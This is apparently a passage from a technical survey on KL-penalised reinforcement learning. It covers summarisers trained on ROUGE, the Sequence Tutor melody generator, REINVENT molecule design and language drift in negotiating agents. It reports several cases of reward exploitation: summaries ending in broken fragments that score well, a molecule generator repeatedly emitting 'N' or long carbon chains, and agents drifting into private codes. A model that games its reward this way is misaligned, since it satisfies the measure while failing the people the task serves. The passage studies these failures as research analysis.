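Reward-only training gave the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores but by far the least readable summaries. It started from the same likelihood-trained parameters as the mixture of reward and likelihood training, so that initialization was not enough to keep the model fluent. The mixture scored somewhat lower on ROUGE-L but had the best human ratings. Its lead over likelihood training is small, and the paper gives no error bars, but the drop in readability from 6.76 with likelihood training to 4.18 with reward alone is hard to attribute to chance.

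The most common fault in the reward-only model's summaries was a run of short, broken sentences at the end. Its summary of an article about the racing driver Jenson Button began sensibly but ended with fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." That summary had a ROUGE-1 score of 50.00, compared with 44.00 for the mixture and 41.58 for likelihood training. The mixture, which added the likelihood loss, produced a more readable summary but wrongly called Button somebody's team-mate.

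Using ROUGE-2 as the reward instead did not solve the problem. Summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence. Paulus and colleagues warned against optimising ROUGE alone for long summaries.

### How a mixed loss differs from a KL penalty

A likelihood loss and a KL penalty both keep a policy near ordinary text, but the likelihood loss requires a reference output for each training input. In translation and summarisation, these references are already available because computing BLEU and ROUGE requires them too. In Li and colleagues' simulated conversations, however, most turns reply to text a chatbot has just generated, so no human reply exists. A KL penalty requires only the frozen model, which can assign a probability to any reply.

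The likelihood loss and the KL penalty also act on different text. The likelihood loss is computed only on reference outputs, where it trains the model to predict each word from the reference words before it. Once the summariser has written "Lewis Hamilton has.", the loss has no term for what should follow, unless some reference happens to begin the same way. It can affect such cases only indirectly, through the parameters shared by all predictions. A KL penalty compares the policy with the prior at every position of the text the policy has sampled, including the broken parts.

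The likelihood loss also uses the opposite order of divergence, KL(data‖π) rather than KL(π‖p). It therefore depends only on how much probability the reference outputs lose, while the KL penalty also depends on where that probability goes. Suppose a policy moves 10 per cent of its probability to an output that never occurs in the data, reducing the probability of every other output by the same proportion. The likelihood loss rises by about 0.1 nats, whatever the new output is. KL(π‖p) is 0.37 nats if the output is a sensible paraphrase with a prior probability of one in a thousand, and 1.06 nats if it is gibberish with a prior probability of one in a million.

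The likelihood loss has some advantages over a KL penalty. It penalises the model more heavily for dropping common outputs. It also pulls the model towards the data, so it can keep correcting the pretrained model's mistakes, whereas a KL penalty preserves them. Li and colleagues' pretrained chatbot, for example, gave "I don't know" a high probability, and a KL penalty for moving away from that model would have favoured the same dull answer.

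### Overwriting the pretrained policy

Jaques and colleagues criticised MIXER, Bahdanau and colleagues' actor-critic method and Li and colleagues' chatbot for using maximum-likelihood training mainly to get reinforcement learning started. They argued that the later training overwrites what the model learned from data and does nothing to keep its outputs diverse. The criticism fits MIXER's final stage well, but it is a little unfair to Li and colleagues, whose coherence reward kept a likelihood-trained model in the objective, and to Bahdanau and colleagues, who added a likelihood term in some runs.

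Overwriting the pretrained model does no harm if the reward is complete, that is, if it measures everything one wants from the output. The model is then only a rough first attempt at the task, and there is no reason to preserve it where the reward favours something else. Jaques and colleagues described the earlier methods as assuming a complete reward. But the human ratings collected by Wu and colleagues and by Paulus and colleagues show that BLEU and ROUGE are incomplete, and Li and colleagues said the same of their own reward.

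Later work on translation suggests that the word "overwritten" can also overstate how much a model learns from the reward. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) noted that REINFORCE can reinforce only the words it samples, and that a pretrained translator mostly samples words that already have high probability. In their simulations, the best word became the most probable within 100,000 steps only if it had started as the second most probable. In a real German–English system, reinforcement learning raised BLEU from 30.31 to 30.73, while the average entropy of the next-word distribution fell from 3.45 to 2.82.

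They argued that such gains may come largely from this concentration of probability rather than from the content of the reward. In simulation, even a constant reward, which carries no information about quality, made the distribution more concentrated. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) adds that reinforcement learning had trouble improving on stronger translation systems. So for translation systems of this kind, training could leave the pretrained model's preferences largely intact while reducing the variety of its output.

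A melody generator has no reference melody to match or formula for beauty, so its reward can't be defended as a complete measure of quality. Jaques and colleagues used music-theory rules to correct particular faults and relied on the fixed prior to preserve the rest of what the model had learned.

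## Sequence Tutor: tuning a melody generator with music-theory rewards

Natasha Jaques interned in the summer of 2016 at Magenta, a Google project that applies machine learning to music and art. The project's recurrent networks could write melodies, but they tended to get stuck on one note and wander without overall shape. In November 2016, Jaques described a remedy called RL Tuner in Magenta's *Tuning Recurrent Networks with Reinforcement Learning*. RL Tuner uses reinforcement learning to train the network to follow some rules of composition, and a frozen copy of the original network to keep it close to what it learned from real songs. According to Jaques's *Improving RNN Sequence Generation with RL*, a workshop paper on the method appeared in April 2017 and the full paper, which renamed it Sequence Tutor, that August.

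The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* cites the 2017 paper as a predecessor of the KL penalty in language models, but lists it as work on dialogue agents. The paper's experiments were on melodies and molecules, and the chatbot study came two years later.

### One network, three copies

The pretrained model was an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from each step to the next, with a single layer of 100 cells. Jaques and colleagues trained it on single-voice melodies from 30,000 songs in MIDI, a file format that stores notes rather than sound. At each time step the network chooses one of 38 events. *Automated composition of Galician Xota* (Mira, Coutinho and colleagues, 2023), which later reused the code, explains that 36 of these events start a note in a three-octave range, one ends the current note, and one lets the current note or silence continue.

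On held-out melodies, the network predicted the next event correctly 92 per cent of the time, with an average loss of 0.25 nats. That accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because continuations of a note are easy to predict. If a time step is a sixteenth note, they make up three of the four events in every quarter note.

Reinforcement learning begins with three copies of this network. The Q-network is trained, and its outputs determine the policy. The target network supplies the training targets and moves 1 per cent of the way towards the Q-network at each update. The Reward RNN stays fixed and serves as the pretrained prior. Given the melody so far, s, it returns a probability p(a|s) for each possible next event a.

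### Rules from a counterpoint textbook

The researchers wrote the reward as a set of small programs that check a melody as it grows. They drew on their own knowledge of music and on Robert Gauldin's textbook *A Practical Approach to Eighteenth-Century Counterpoint*. As Magenta lists them, the rules favour melodies with these properties:

- The notes belong to one key. The first note, and the first note of the last bar, are the tonic, which is the key's home note (C in C major).
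- No note sounds more than four times in a row, unless a rest or a held note intervenes.
- The melody moves mostly in small steps, with some larger harmonious intervals. It avoids awkward intervals and jumps of more than an octave.
- After a large leap, the melody moves back in the opposite direction. Two leaps in the same direction lower the reward.
- The highest note occurs only once, and so does the lowest.
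- The melody does not correlate strongly with itself when shifted by one, two or three beats.
- The melody contains motifs, which the program defines as bars with at least three different notes, and it repeats motifs that it has already played.

The rewards differ greatly in size. Each excessive repetition of a note subtracts 100 points, while a unique highest or lowest note adds only 3, and only at the end of the melody.

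Some of the programs are also cruder than the rules they implement. Mira and colleagues point out that the tonic rule checks only the first and last events, so a melody that opens with a rest and then plays the tonic gets no reward. The program for repeated motifs detects only exact repeats, although composers usually vary a theme when they bring it back.

Jaques and colleagues called the rules an incomplete measure of success, and Magenta warned that a model trained on them alone might exploit the scoring with a simple tune. The reward should therefore correct the model trained on real songs without replacing it.

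### Three learning algorithms

The objective is the one from KL control, with a reward and a penalty at every event:

E over melodies from π of [ Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ)/c − KL( π(·|sₜ) ‖ p(·|sₜ) ) ]

Here r is the music-theory reward and c is the KL coefficient. Jaques and colleagues report results for c = 0.5, so one point of reward offsets two nats of divergence. They tried other values and chose 0.5 because they thought it produced the best-sounding melodies.

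On average, each event the policy samples adds r(s, a)/c + log p(a|s) − log π(a|s) to the objective. The simplest of the three algorithms drops the last term. What remains doesn't depend on the policy's own probabilities, so ordinary Q-learning can treat it as the reward. The network learns to match

Q(s, a) = log p(a|s) + r(s, a)/c + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the melody after event a. Without the dropped term, which is the penalty's entropy bonus, the best policy always plays the event with the highest Q-value. Magenta acknowledged that this variant lacks the entropy term, and gave this as the reason for trying the other two.

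Ψ-learning keeps the entropy. Let Ψ(s, a) be the value of an event, again including its log probability under the prior. By the same derivation as for the whole-sequence optimum π*, the best policy in each state is

π(a|s) = exp Ψ(s, a) / Σ over b of exp Ψ(s, b)

The value of the state is then log Σ exp Ψ(s, a), which takes the place of the maximum in the learning rule:

Ψ(s, a) = log p(a|s) + r(s, a)/c + γ · log Σ over a′ of exp Ψ(s′, a′)

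Unlike the original Ψ-learning, whose prior moved with the policy, the generalised version in Sequence Tutor uses the frozen pretrained network throughout.

G-learning leaves the prior out of the learned value and multiplies it back in when the policy chooses an event:

G(s, a) = r(s, a)/c + γ · log Σ over a′ of p(a′|s′) · exp G(s′, a′)

π(a|s) is proportional to p(a|s) · exp G(s, a)

Substituting Ψ(s, a) = log p(a|s) + G(s, a) into the Ψ-learning rule gives the G-learning rule, and the two policies become identical. With exact learning, Ψ-learning and G-learning would therefore produce the same melodies. If their results differ, the cause must be how the networks train, not the objective.

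The choice of a melody's last note shows how the objectives differ. Suppose the previous four notes were all C, and the prior assigns a probability of 0.90 to another C, 0.06 to D and 0.04 to A. The reward is −100 for another C and 0 for D or A.

| Objective | C again | D | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior, no training | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Rules alone | 0 | any split | any split |
| Rules plus log p (Q-learning) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
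| Rules plus full KL penalty (Ψ and G) | about 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

All three objectives eliminate the fifth C, but they differ in how they choose between D and A, which the rules treat equally. The rules alone leave that choice to chance. Q-learning with the log-prior reward always picks the more probable note. Only the full KL penalty keeps D and A in the proportions that the model learned from songs.

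The experiments depart from this ideal by using a discount factor γ of 0.5, so a reward eight events away counts for 1/256 of its value. Later KL penalties shrink at the same rate. The algorithms thus aim for short-sighted versions of π*, which is optimal for the melody as a whole.

### How well the models followed the rules

Jaques and colleagues generated 100,000 melodies from each model and checked them against the rules.

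| Measure | Pretrained | Q | Ψ | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes in excessive repetitions | 63.3% | 0.0% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Notes out of key | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 28.7% |
| Autocorrelation at lag 1 | −0.16 | −0.11 | −0.10 | 0.55 |
| Leaps resolved | 77.2% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
| Melodies starting on the tonic | 0.9% | 28.8% | 28.7% | 0.0% |
| Melodies with a unique highest note | 64.7% | 56.4% | 59.4% | 37.1% |
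| Melodies with a unique lowest note | 49.4% | 51.9% | 58.3% | 56.5% |
| Notes in a motif | 5.9% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Notes in a repeated motif | 0.007% | 0.11% | 0.09% | 0.01% |

Tuning most clearly helped by ending excessive repetition, which was the pretrained model's worst fault and carried the largest penalty. At c = 0.5, the 100-point penalty equals 200 nats, which is larger than any plausible difference in log-probability under the prior. The models trained with Q-learning and Ψ-learning also resolved more leaps and placed about three-quarters of their notes in motifs.

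The models did worse where the reward was small or came late. Fewer melodies had a unique highest note after training than before. Jaques and colleagues attribute this to the small reward of 3 points, and the discount probably contributed. Eight events before the end of a melody, those 3 points are worth only about 0.01, so the model loses almost no reward by repeating its highest note.

The last row of the table, which relates to the problem that prompted the work, shows that notes in repeated motifs became about 15 times as common with Q-learning but still made up only about one note in 900. A melody that never returns to an idea has little large-scale form, even if its individual bars are varied. Mira and colleagues make a similar criticism, that none of the rules addresses long-term structure and that the method made relatively minor changes. Sequence Tutor made melodies less monotonous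 and more orderly from note to note, but these figures are little evidence that the melodies acquired a theme.

G-learning performed much worse than Ψ-learning on several rules, although both have the same optimum. Jaques and colleagues suggest this is because G-learning mixes the prior directly into the policy, and the prior strongly favours repeating notes. But the prior has the same weight in the Ψ-learning objective, so this can explain the gap only if one of the networks was still far from its optimum.

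The starting weights may have contributed. The pretrained network's outputs are log probabilities, up to a constant. The first policy equals the prior if these outputs are used as initial Ψ-values, but is proportional to p² if they are used as initial G-values, because the prior is then counted twice. With G-values, an event with a prior probability of 0.90, alongside others at 0.06 and 0.04, starts at 0.99. It is unclear whether this affected a run of three million steps, since the researchers did not vary the starting weights.

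### Probability under the prior

Jaques and colleagues also checked whether the models had kept what they learned from songs. Every 100,000 steps, they generated 100 melodies and averaged log p(a|s), the log probability that the frozen network assigns to the trained model's outputs. For comparison, they trained another model on the music rules alone, starting from the same pretrained weights.

The average fell in every run as the models learned the rules. It reached −3.65 in the rules-only run and stayed higher throughout in the Q, Ψ and G models. For comparison, the pretrained network's average on real held-out melodies is about −0.25. Starting from a pretrained model was not enough to keep the policy near the data once training optimised the reward, as was also the case with Paulus and colleagues' summariser.

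Jaques and colleagues somewhat overstate the loss when they call the rules-only policy essentially random with respect to the prior. They note that −3.65 corresponds to a probability of 0.026, about one in 38, but choosing evenly among 38 events averages −3.64 only if the prior is uniform. If the prior gives 0.90 to one event and splits the rest equally among the others, a random choice averages about −5.8. The pretrained network was usually confident, so a random policy would probably have scored well below the rules-only model.

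The comparison shows that adding the prior to the objective keeps log p higher. This is roughly what one would expect, because log p is part of the reward in the Q variant and part of the penalty in the other two. The paper does not report the policy's entropy, and a model that always played the most probable event could also have a high average log p.

The G-learning results give another reason for caution. Of the three variants, G had the highest average log p, yet 28.7 per cent of its notes were out of key, compared with 0.1 per cent for the prior. This is possible because the frozen network assigns each event a probability given the melody so far. Once a melody has moved into another key, more notes from that key may well be probable, and holding or repeating a note is probable almost anywhere. Each step can therefore be probable under the prior even when the melody as a whole is unlike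 anything in the data.

Raising c increased the average log p of all three variants, as the theory predicts. But the researchers preferred the sound of the melodies at c = 0.5 to those at the setting that stayed closest to the data.

### What listeners heard

A melody that follows the rules may not be pleasant, so Jaques and colleagues recruited listeners through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each listener heard two randomly chosen melodies and judged which was better and by how much. The study collected 192 ratings, and each model's melodies appeared in about 90 comparisons.

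Listeners rated all three tuned models significantly above the pretrained one (p < 0.001). They also preferred the Q and Ψ melodies to the G melodies, but showed no significant preference between Q and Ψ. The researchers had similar impressions, finding the pretrained melodies dull and sometimes discordant, the G melodies energetic but chaotic, and the Q and Ψ melodies the most pleasant.

This is good evidence that the rules improved on the pretrained model, but that model was weak. Almost two-thirds of its notes were excessively repeated. Mira and colleagues later trained a similar but larger network on a few hundred folk dances from Galicia, Spain. Even before reinforcement learning, it followed several of the Magenta rules better than Magenta's network did. Some of the faults that Sequence Tutor removed may therefore have been specific to Magenta's network and its training data.

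The study gives much weaker support to the KL penalty itself, because listeners compared the prior alone with the prior plus rules and never heard the rules-only model. Testing the claim that a reward should not replace the model of the data requires comparing the rules alone with the rules plus the prior. Paulus and colleagues made the equivalent comparison for summaries in 2017, and readers found the reward-only summaries far less readable. The same could be true of melodies, but the reward here directly penalizes monotony, so melodies from the rules alone might have been quite acceptable.

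The ratings also don't show that the entropy term matters. Q-learning, which lacks this term, did as well as Ψ-learning with listeners and on most of the rules. A log-prior reward may be sufficient for this task, or the test may have been unable to detect the benefit of entropy. Entropy keeps a model from repeating the same few melodies, but a listener who hears one melody from each of two models can't notice such repetition. According to the paper's abstract, the method preserves the diversity of samples, but the melody experiment doesn't measure how much samples differ from one another.

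The researchers thought the riff at the end of one sample from the Q model sounded familiar, and they offered this as a sign that the tuned models remembered their training songs. The riff may well echo the data, but one sample chosen from many is weak evidence.

### Correcting a model of the data

The case for correcting a pretrained model with a reward is that people can describe certain faults, such as a note that repeats too often, far more easily than they can describe what makes a melody good. Training on songs captures many regularities that nobody has written down, but it picks up the faults too. The KL penalty lets the reward determine the qualities it measures and leaves the rest to the pretrained model.

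Jaques and colleagues thought this could be useful beyond music. They suggested, for example, that rules could reduce the social biases that language models learn from text. They conceded that writing a reward by hand may seem unappealing, but argued that training on data alone limits a model to the quality of the available data.

However, the KL penalty also preserves the prior's faults. In Sequence Tutor, excessive repetition disappeared because someone had noticed it and written a rule that deducted 100 points for it. Faults without such a rule remain in the model, whether they are dull melodies or biases in text. The method therefore works best when the pretrained model is good overall and its faults are few and easy to identify. This was only partly true of Sequence Tutor's pretrained network, because most of the notes it generated were repetitions.

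The prior may also be too confident for the reward to change it. Mira and colleagues had this problem when they adapted the code to the Xota, a Galician dance with two contrasting sections. They wrote new rules for its rhythm, intervals and cadences, and trained a network on 712 melody files, transposed into other keys to enlarge the set. In preliminary trials they pretrained the network for 20,000 steps, as Magenta's instructions suggested. It overfitted, assigning nearly all the probability to one event at each step, and did not adapt to the rules.

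This follows from the formula for the optimal policy. At c = 0.5, a reward of 3 points raises an event's probability from 0.01 to about 0.80, but from one in a million to only about 0.0004. Mira and colleagues solved the problem by stopping pretraining at step 1,351, when accuracy on held-out pieces peaked at 78 per cent. The network then still assigned reasonable probability to several events at each step, so the music-theory rewards could change which ones it favoured.

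For KL control, a good pretrained prior must therefore have a low loss on the training data and also leave some probability on the outputs that the reward is meant to encourage. A larger reward or a smaller c could push the model toward outputs the prior considers unlikely, but that would weaken the prior's influence everywhere, including on choices where it was a better guide than the reward.

The rules also limit the method. *MusicRL*, which later trained a music generator on human preferences, argues that rewards built from music theory tend to apply only to particular kinds of music and only partly match what people like. Listeners did prefer Sequence Tutor's tuned melodies, so the rules were of some use. But a penalty for leaving the prior can only limit the damage from a poor reward, and whether the melodies improve still depends on what the reward measures.

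## Molecule generators held close to a pretrained model, 2017

Software can compute many of the properties that matter in a drug, so a reward for molecules seems easier to write than a reward for melodies. In 2017, two groups used such rewards to tune pretrained molecule generators. Jaques and colleagues did so as a second test of Sequence Tutor, and a team at the drug company AstraZeneca built REINVENT, which drug designers still use.

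### Molecules as strings

SMILES is a notation for writing a molecule as a line of text. Letters stand for atoms, and hydrogen is usually left out. Parentheses enclose a branch, "=" marks a double bond, and matching digits mark the two atoms that join to close a ring. Lower-case letters stand for atoms in an aromatic ring such as benzene. Amphetamine, for example, is written CC(N)Cc1ccccc1, a short carbon chain with a nitrogen branch, attached to a ring of six carbons.

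An open-source library, RDKit, can check whether a generated string describes a possible molecule. Jaques and colleagues used it to build a reward from three standard measures:

- logP compares how well a molecule dissolves in octanol, an oily solvent, and in water, on a base-10 logarithmic scale.
- Synthetic accessibility (SA) runs from 1 to 10 and is lower for molecules that are easier to make.
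- QED estimates how much a molecule resembles a drug.

Such scores are easy to exploit because each measures only part of what a chemist wants but assigns a number to any valid string. Lengthening a carbon chain makes a molecule oilier, which can raise its logP far above any value useful in a drug. The one-letter string "N" is valid and represents ammonia, which is easy to make but useless as a drug candidate.

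### Sequence Tutor's molecule experiment

Jaques and colleagues pretrained a network on SMILES strings with the same settings as their melody network. Only about a third of the strings it generated were valid. The reward favoured validity, high logP, easy synthesis and high QED, and penalised carbon rings of more than six atoms.

The model exploited this reward by generating "N" repeatedly and by producing long carbon chains with an unrealistically high logP. The researchers added penalties for strings shorter than any in the training data and for runs of carbon longer than any there. A prior learned from those data should already discourage such strings, so the hand-written penalties partly duplicated what the prior was meant to do. The prior did little to prevent carbon chains because, as Jaques and colleagues note, it gives carbon a high probability.

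With the extra penalties in place and a KL coefficient c of 2.85, they compared 100,000 strings from each model.

| Measure | Pretrained | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Valid strings | 30.3% | 35.8% |
| Mean logP | 2.07 | 4.21 |
| Mean QED | 0.678 | 0.417 |
| Mean SA penalty | −2.77 | −1.79 |
| Mean ring penalty | −0.096 | −0.001 |

Nearly two-thirds of the tuned model's strings were still invalid. LogP is a base-10 logarithm, so a molecule with a logP of 2.07 favours octanol over water by a factor of about 120, and one with a logP of 4.21 by a factor of about 16,000.

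QED, a measure of drug-likeness, fell by more than a third even though it was part of the reward. Jaques and colleagues attributed this to the model generating simpler molecules with more carbon, which are more likely to be valid and to score well on logP and SA. Training thus raised the easier terms of the reward at the expense of drug-likeness. Jaques and colleagues suggested a larger reward for QED, which would again require the trainer to correct the reward by hand.

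It is also slightly unclear which algorithm produced these figures. The researchers write that they used Ψ-learning because it had worked best on melodies, but they label the column Q in the results table. The difference matters because the Q-learning variant lacks the entropy bonus of a full KL penalty. They reported no run without the prior, so the experiment can't show how much exploitation the prior prevented.

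### REINVENT's augmented likelihood

In *Molecular de-novo design through deep reinforcement learning* (2017), Olivecrona, Blaschke and colleagues trained a recurrent network on 1.5 million molecules from ChEMBL, a database of compounds with measured biological activity. The network generated valid strings 94 per cent of the time. They froze one copy of it, called the Prior, and trained another, called the Agent.

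A scoring function S(y) rates each finished string from −1 to 1. The Agent's target for the string is what Olivecrona and colleagues call the augmented likelihood:

log p(y) + σ · S(y)

Here p is the Prior and σ sets the strength of the score. At each step the Agent generates 128 strings, and training reduces the squared gap between this target and the Agent's own log-likelihood:

L(y) = [ log p(y) + σ · S(y) − log π(y) ]²

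If the gap were zero for every string, the Agent's distribution would be

π(y) = p(y) · exp(σ · S(y))

Apart from the normalising constant Z, this is the optimal policy under a KL penalty with reward S and coefficient β = 1/σ. For example, a σ of 7 corresponds to a β of about 0.14.

### What the missing constant changes

Without Z, the target probabilities generally don't add up to 1, so no policy can match them all. In the first section's example with outputs A, B and C, they add up to 2.38 at β = 1. The best policy under the KL penalty falls short of every target by log 2.38, or 0.87 nats, so it still has a REINVENT loss of 0.75 on every output.

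Training can still lead to the right policy. Korkmaz, Izdebski and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Efficient Generative Molecular Optimization with Joint Self-Improvement*, differentiate the loss for a string sampled from the Agent and get

∇L(y) = −2σ · [ S(y) − β · log( π(y) / p(y) ) ] · ∇ log π(y)

Reducing the loss therefore amounts to running REINFORCE with the score minus the sampled KL penalty as the reward. Including log Z in the target would shift the bracketed term by the same amount for every string. Like a baseline in REINFORCE, this shift would change the variance of the updates but not their expected value, provided the strings are freshly sampled from the policy.

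This argument fails when training reuses old strings. Thomas, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE-ING Chemical Language Models for Drug Discovery*, list experience replay, in which the model trains again on stored high-scoring molecules, among REINVENT's components. Stored strings do not follow the current policy's distribution, so the shift no longer averages out. If Z is above 1, replay keeps raising the probability of the stored molecules even when the policy is already optimal. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizable Molecular Generation via Soft-constrained GFlowNets with Rich Chemical Priors*, use a squared loss of the same form but learn log Z as an extra parameter, so the loss can reach zero on strings from any source.

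Olivecrona and colleagues described their method more awkwardly, as REINFORCE with a reward equal to the squared gap divided by the Agent's log-likelihood. This reproduces the loss, but the gradients match only if one also differentiates the reward, which ordinary REINFORCE treats as fixed. Thomas and colleagues plotted this reward and found that, at low σ, it can be high for molecules with a poor score and a very low prior probability. They added that training may never reach such molecules.

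### Avoiding sulphur with and without the Prior

The first test of REINVENT was to generate molecules without sulphur. A valid string without sulphur scored 1, an invalid string scored 0, and a string with sulphur scored −1. Olivecrona and colleagues compared their Agent with three alternatives:

- REINFORCE used the score alone.
- REINFORCE + Prior used log p(y) + σ · S(y) as the reward, which includes the log-prior part of the KL penalty but not its entropy bonus.
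- Action basis was meant to apply the squared loss to each token instead of the whole string. Its printed formula is identical to the whole-string loss, presumably because the square is in the wrong place.

They trained each model for 1,000 steps, repeated the experiment three times and sampled 12,800 strings per model. The last four rows describe only the molecules without sulphur.

| Measure | Prior | Agent | Action basis | REINFORCE | REINFORCE + Prior |
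|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid strings | 94% | 95% | 95% | 98% | 98% |
| Without sulphur | 66% | 98% | 92% | 98% | 92% |
| Molecular weight | 371 | 367 | 372 | 585 | 232 |
| logP (calculated) | 3.36 | 3.37 | 3.39 | 11.3 | 3.05 |
| Rotatable bonds | 5.39 | 5.41 | 6.08 | 30.0 | 2.8 |
| Aromatic rings | 2.26 | 2.26 | 2.09 | 0.57 | 2.11 |

REINFORCE without the Prior scored as well as the Agent, but its molecules were full of long carbon chains. Every valid string without sulphur earned the same score, so the model lost no reward by converging on strings made mostly of the letter C.

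The task required very little departure from the Prior. About 62 per cent of the Prior's strings were already valid and free of sulphur (0.94 × 0.66). At σ = 2, the value used for the Agent, the formula for the optimal policy gives about 98 per cent, at a KL divergence from the Prior of only 0.4 nats. The Agent came close to that result, and its sulphur-free molecules had nearly the same average properties as the Prior's.

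REINFORCE + Prior avoided the carbon chains but produced small, simple molecules, often just two rings joined by a short link. The log-prior reward favours short strings because each extra token can only lower a string's log-likelihood. This reward and a full KL penalty gave very different results here, whereas the melody experiment showed no clear difference between them.

Olivecrona and colleagues found that adding an entropy bonus to REINFORCE + Prior made the model worse at producing valid strings. In theory, a bonus with a weight of 1 gives exactly the KL-penalised objective that the Agent's loss follows. The failure must therefore come from the weight they chose, which they did not report, or from the training.

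The comparison has other weaknesses. The Agent's learning rate was five times that of the two REINFORCE models, Action basis used a σ of 8, and no chemist rated the molecules. Even so, a difference between 5 and 30 rotatable bonds is hard to attribute to tuning, and the experiment includes the reward-only comparison that Sequence Tutor's listening test lacked.

### Celecoxib and the dopamine receptor

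In a second task, the score measured similarity to celecoxib, an anti-inflammatory drug. Olivecrona and colleagues removed 1,804 similar molecules from the training data and trained a new Prior on the rest, lowering celecoxib's log-likelihood from −12.7 to −19.2. With σ = 15, the Agent still generated the drug after 400 steps. After 1,000 steps, about a third of its output was celecoxib and another third was the same molecule without a methyl group.

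These figures allow a check on the formula. Similarity J runs from 0 to 1, and the score was 2J − 1.

| Molecule | log p | Similarity | σ · S | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celecoxib | −19.2 | 1.00 | 15.0 | −4.2 |
| Without the methyl group | −15.2 | 0.87 | 11.1 | −4.1 |

The targets are almost equal, and the Agent did generate the two molecules about equally often. But a target of −4.2 corresponds to a probability of only 1.5 per cent, while the observed share was about 33 per cent. The missing constant can account for this gap. Most molecules are unlike celecoxib and have negative scores, so the probabilities corresponding to the targets add up to much less than 1, and a real policy has to scale them up.

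Two molecules made up two-thirds of the output even though the objective included the Prior. At this setting, the score could shift one molecule's log-likelihood by up to 30 nats relative to another's, more than enough to offset celecoxib's low prior probability.

The third task was to generate molecules that a classifier predicted would act on a dopamine receptor. With σ = 7, the share of predicted actives rose from 3 to 97 per cent. Olivecrona and colleagues also tested the model on known active molecules kept out of the classifier's training data. The Agent's probability of generating one of these rose from 0.17 to 40.2 per thousand strings, so it had learned more than how to exploit the classifier's errors. When they also removed all known actives from the Prior's training data, the probability rose from 0.05 to 15.0 per thousand. The first Prior's probability was roughly three times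 the second's, and the gap between their Agents was nearly as large, as one would expect if the score multiplies the Prior's probabilities.

### Later evidence on exploitation

The effect of the Prior depends heavily on σ. In *Reinvent 4*, Loeffler, He and colleagues (2024) describe a version with a default σ of 128 and scores from 0 to 1, so the best score multiplies a molecule's odds by about 10⁵⁵ relative to the worst. In one test they rewarded molecules with a weight of at least 1,500, far heavier than typical drugs. The Agent learned to make them although their log-likelihood under the Prior was below −75. When the researchers reversed the reward after 500 rounds of training, the Agent returned to small molecules within about 50 more rounds.

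Thomas and colleagues warn that generators trained to design molecules that act on another protein, JNK3, can drift toward impractical molecules. Tying the generator more closely to the prior made its molecules more probable under the prior but slightly slowed the rise in score. *ACEGEN* (2024) likewise found that tying the agent to its prior raised the share of molecules that passed chemical filters but lowered the score somewhat.

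### What REINVENT took from Sequence Tutor

The REINVENT paper cites the November 2016 preprint by Jaques and colleagues for the idea of prior likelihood, which it says reduces the risk of the network forgetting what it first learned. It calls its own method similar in concept. It describes the earlier method as adding the log-likelihood under the prior to the reward, but that description fits only the Q-learning variant.

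Olivecrona and colleagues presented their new loss as a way to avoid the handwritten penalties and overly simple molecules of the earlier molecule experiment. They claimed a significant improvement over the earlier method but never ran it. Their closest comparison, REINFORCE + Prior, uses the same reward as the Q-learning variant but a different algorithm. REINVENT's loss has the KL-penalised optimum, although the paper mentions neither KL divergence nor control theory.

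Molecule generators still use this kind of anchor. Klähn, Loeffler and colleagues report in *Generative Active Learning for Molecular Design with REINVENT* (2026) that AstraZeneca uses REINVENT 4, which retains the 2017 loss, in most of its drug discovery programmes. In *Graph Generative Pre-trained Transformer* (2025), Chen, Wang and colleagues instead subtract an explicit KL penalty from the reward when they fine-tune their molecule generator.

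## Language drift in negotiation and translation agents

In molecule design, a fixed program reads every string, so a generator that stops using SMILES notation gets no reward. When two agents exchange messages to complete a task, another neural network reads the messages, and training can change that network too. The agents can then get the reward using any code they share, even one that people can't understand.

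From 2017 onwards, researchers who pretrained agents on human language and then trained them further with a reward for a joint task saw the agents' language lose its natural grammar or meaning. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) call this language drift in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*.

### Why any shared code earns the reward

Suppose a sender has to tell a receiver which of three objects to pick, using the words "book", "hat" and "ball". The words can be paired with the objects in six ways. Only one pairing matches English, but all six earn the full reward if the receiver learns the same pairing as the sender.

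Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, tested a larger version of this game. The sender sees an object with five properties, each with five possible values, and sends one word per property from a vocabulary of 25. The researchers defined a correct word for each value in advance. Two agents that started from random weights almost never used the correct words, yet on new objects they performed only slightly worse at the task than two agents that had first learned some of the predefined language.

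Agents pretrained to write English drift from it partly because they sometimes misread each other, and an odd wording may work better with a particular partner than the normal one. Training reinforces the odd wording, the partner adapts to it, and no term in the objective pulls either agent back to English. Much of English grammar also contributes little to the task. If the partner can work out the message without "the" or a full stop, the sender loses no reward by dropping them.

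Freezing the partner removes much of this freedom because the sender must then write messages that a model trained only on English can interpret.

### Facebook's negotiating agents

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained agents at Facebook's AI laboratory to bargain in English over books, hats and balls. Both agents see the same five to seven items, but each has its own private values for them, which add up to 10 points. In one example with a book, a hat and three balls, the first agent values the book at 6, the hat at 4 and the balls at nothing, while the second values the book at 3, the hat at 1 and each ball at 2. If the first takes the book and hat and the second takes the balls, they score 10 and 6. Each agent records the final deal separately, and both score zero if the records differ or they fail to agree.

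Lewis and colleagues pretrained a recurrent network on 5,808 negotiations between people. It wrote fluent English but compromised too readily, so they trained it further with REINFORCE, using the points it won as the reward. When they updated both agents in a negotiation, the language diverged from human language. They report this divergence in a single sentence, without figures or samples.

Lewis and colleagues used two methods to limit language drift in their negotiation agent. They froze its partner at the pretrained weights, and they made one likelihood update on the human dialogues after every four reinforcement learning updates. The likelihood updates serve the same purpose as Paulus and colleagues' mixed loss for summaries, but in separate steps.

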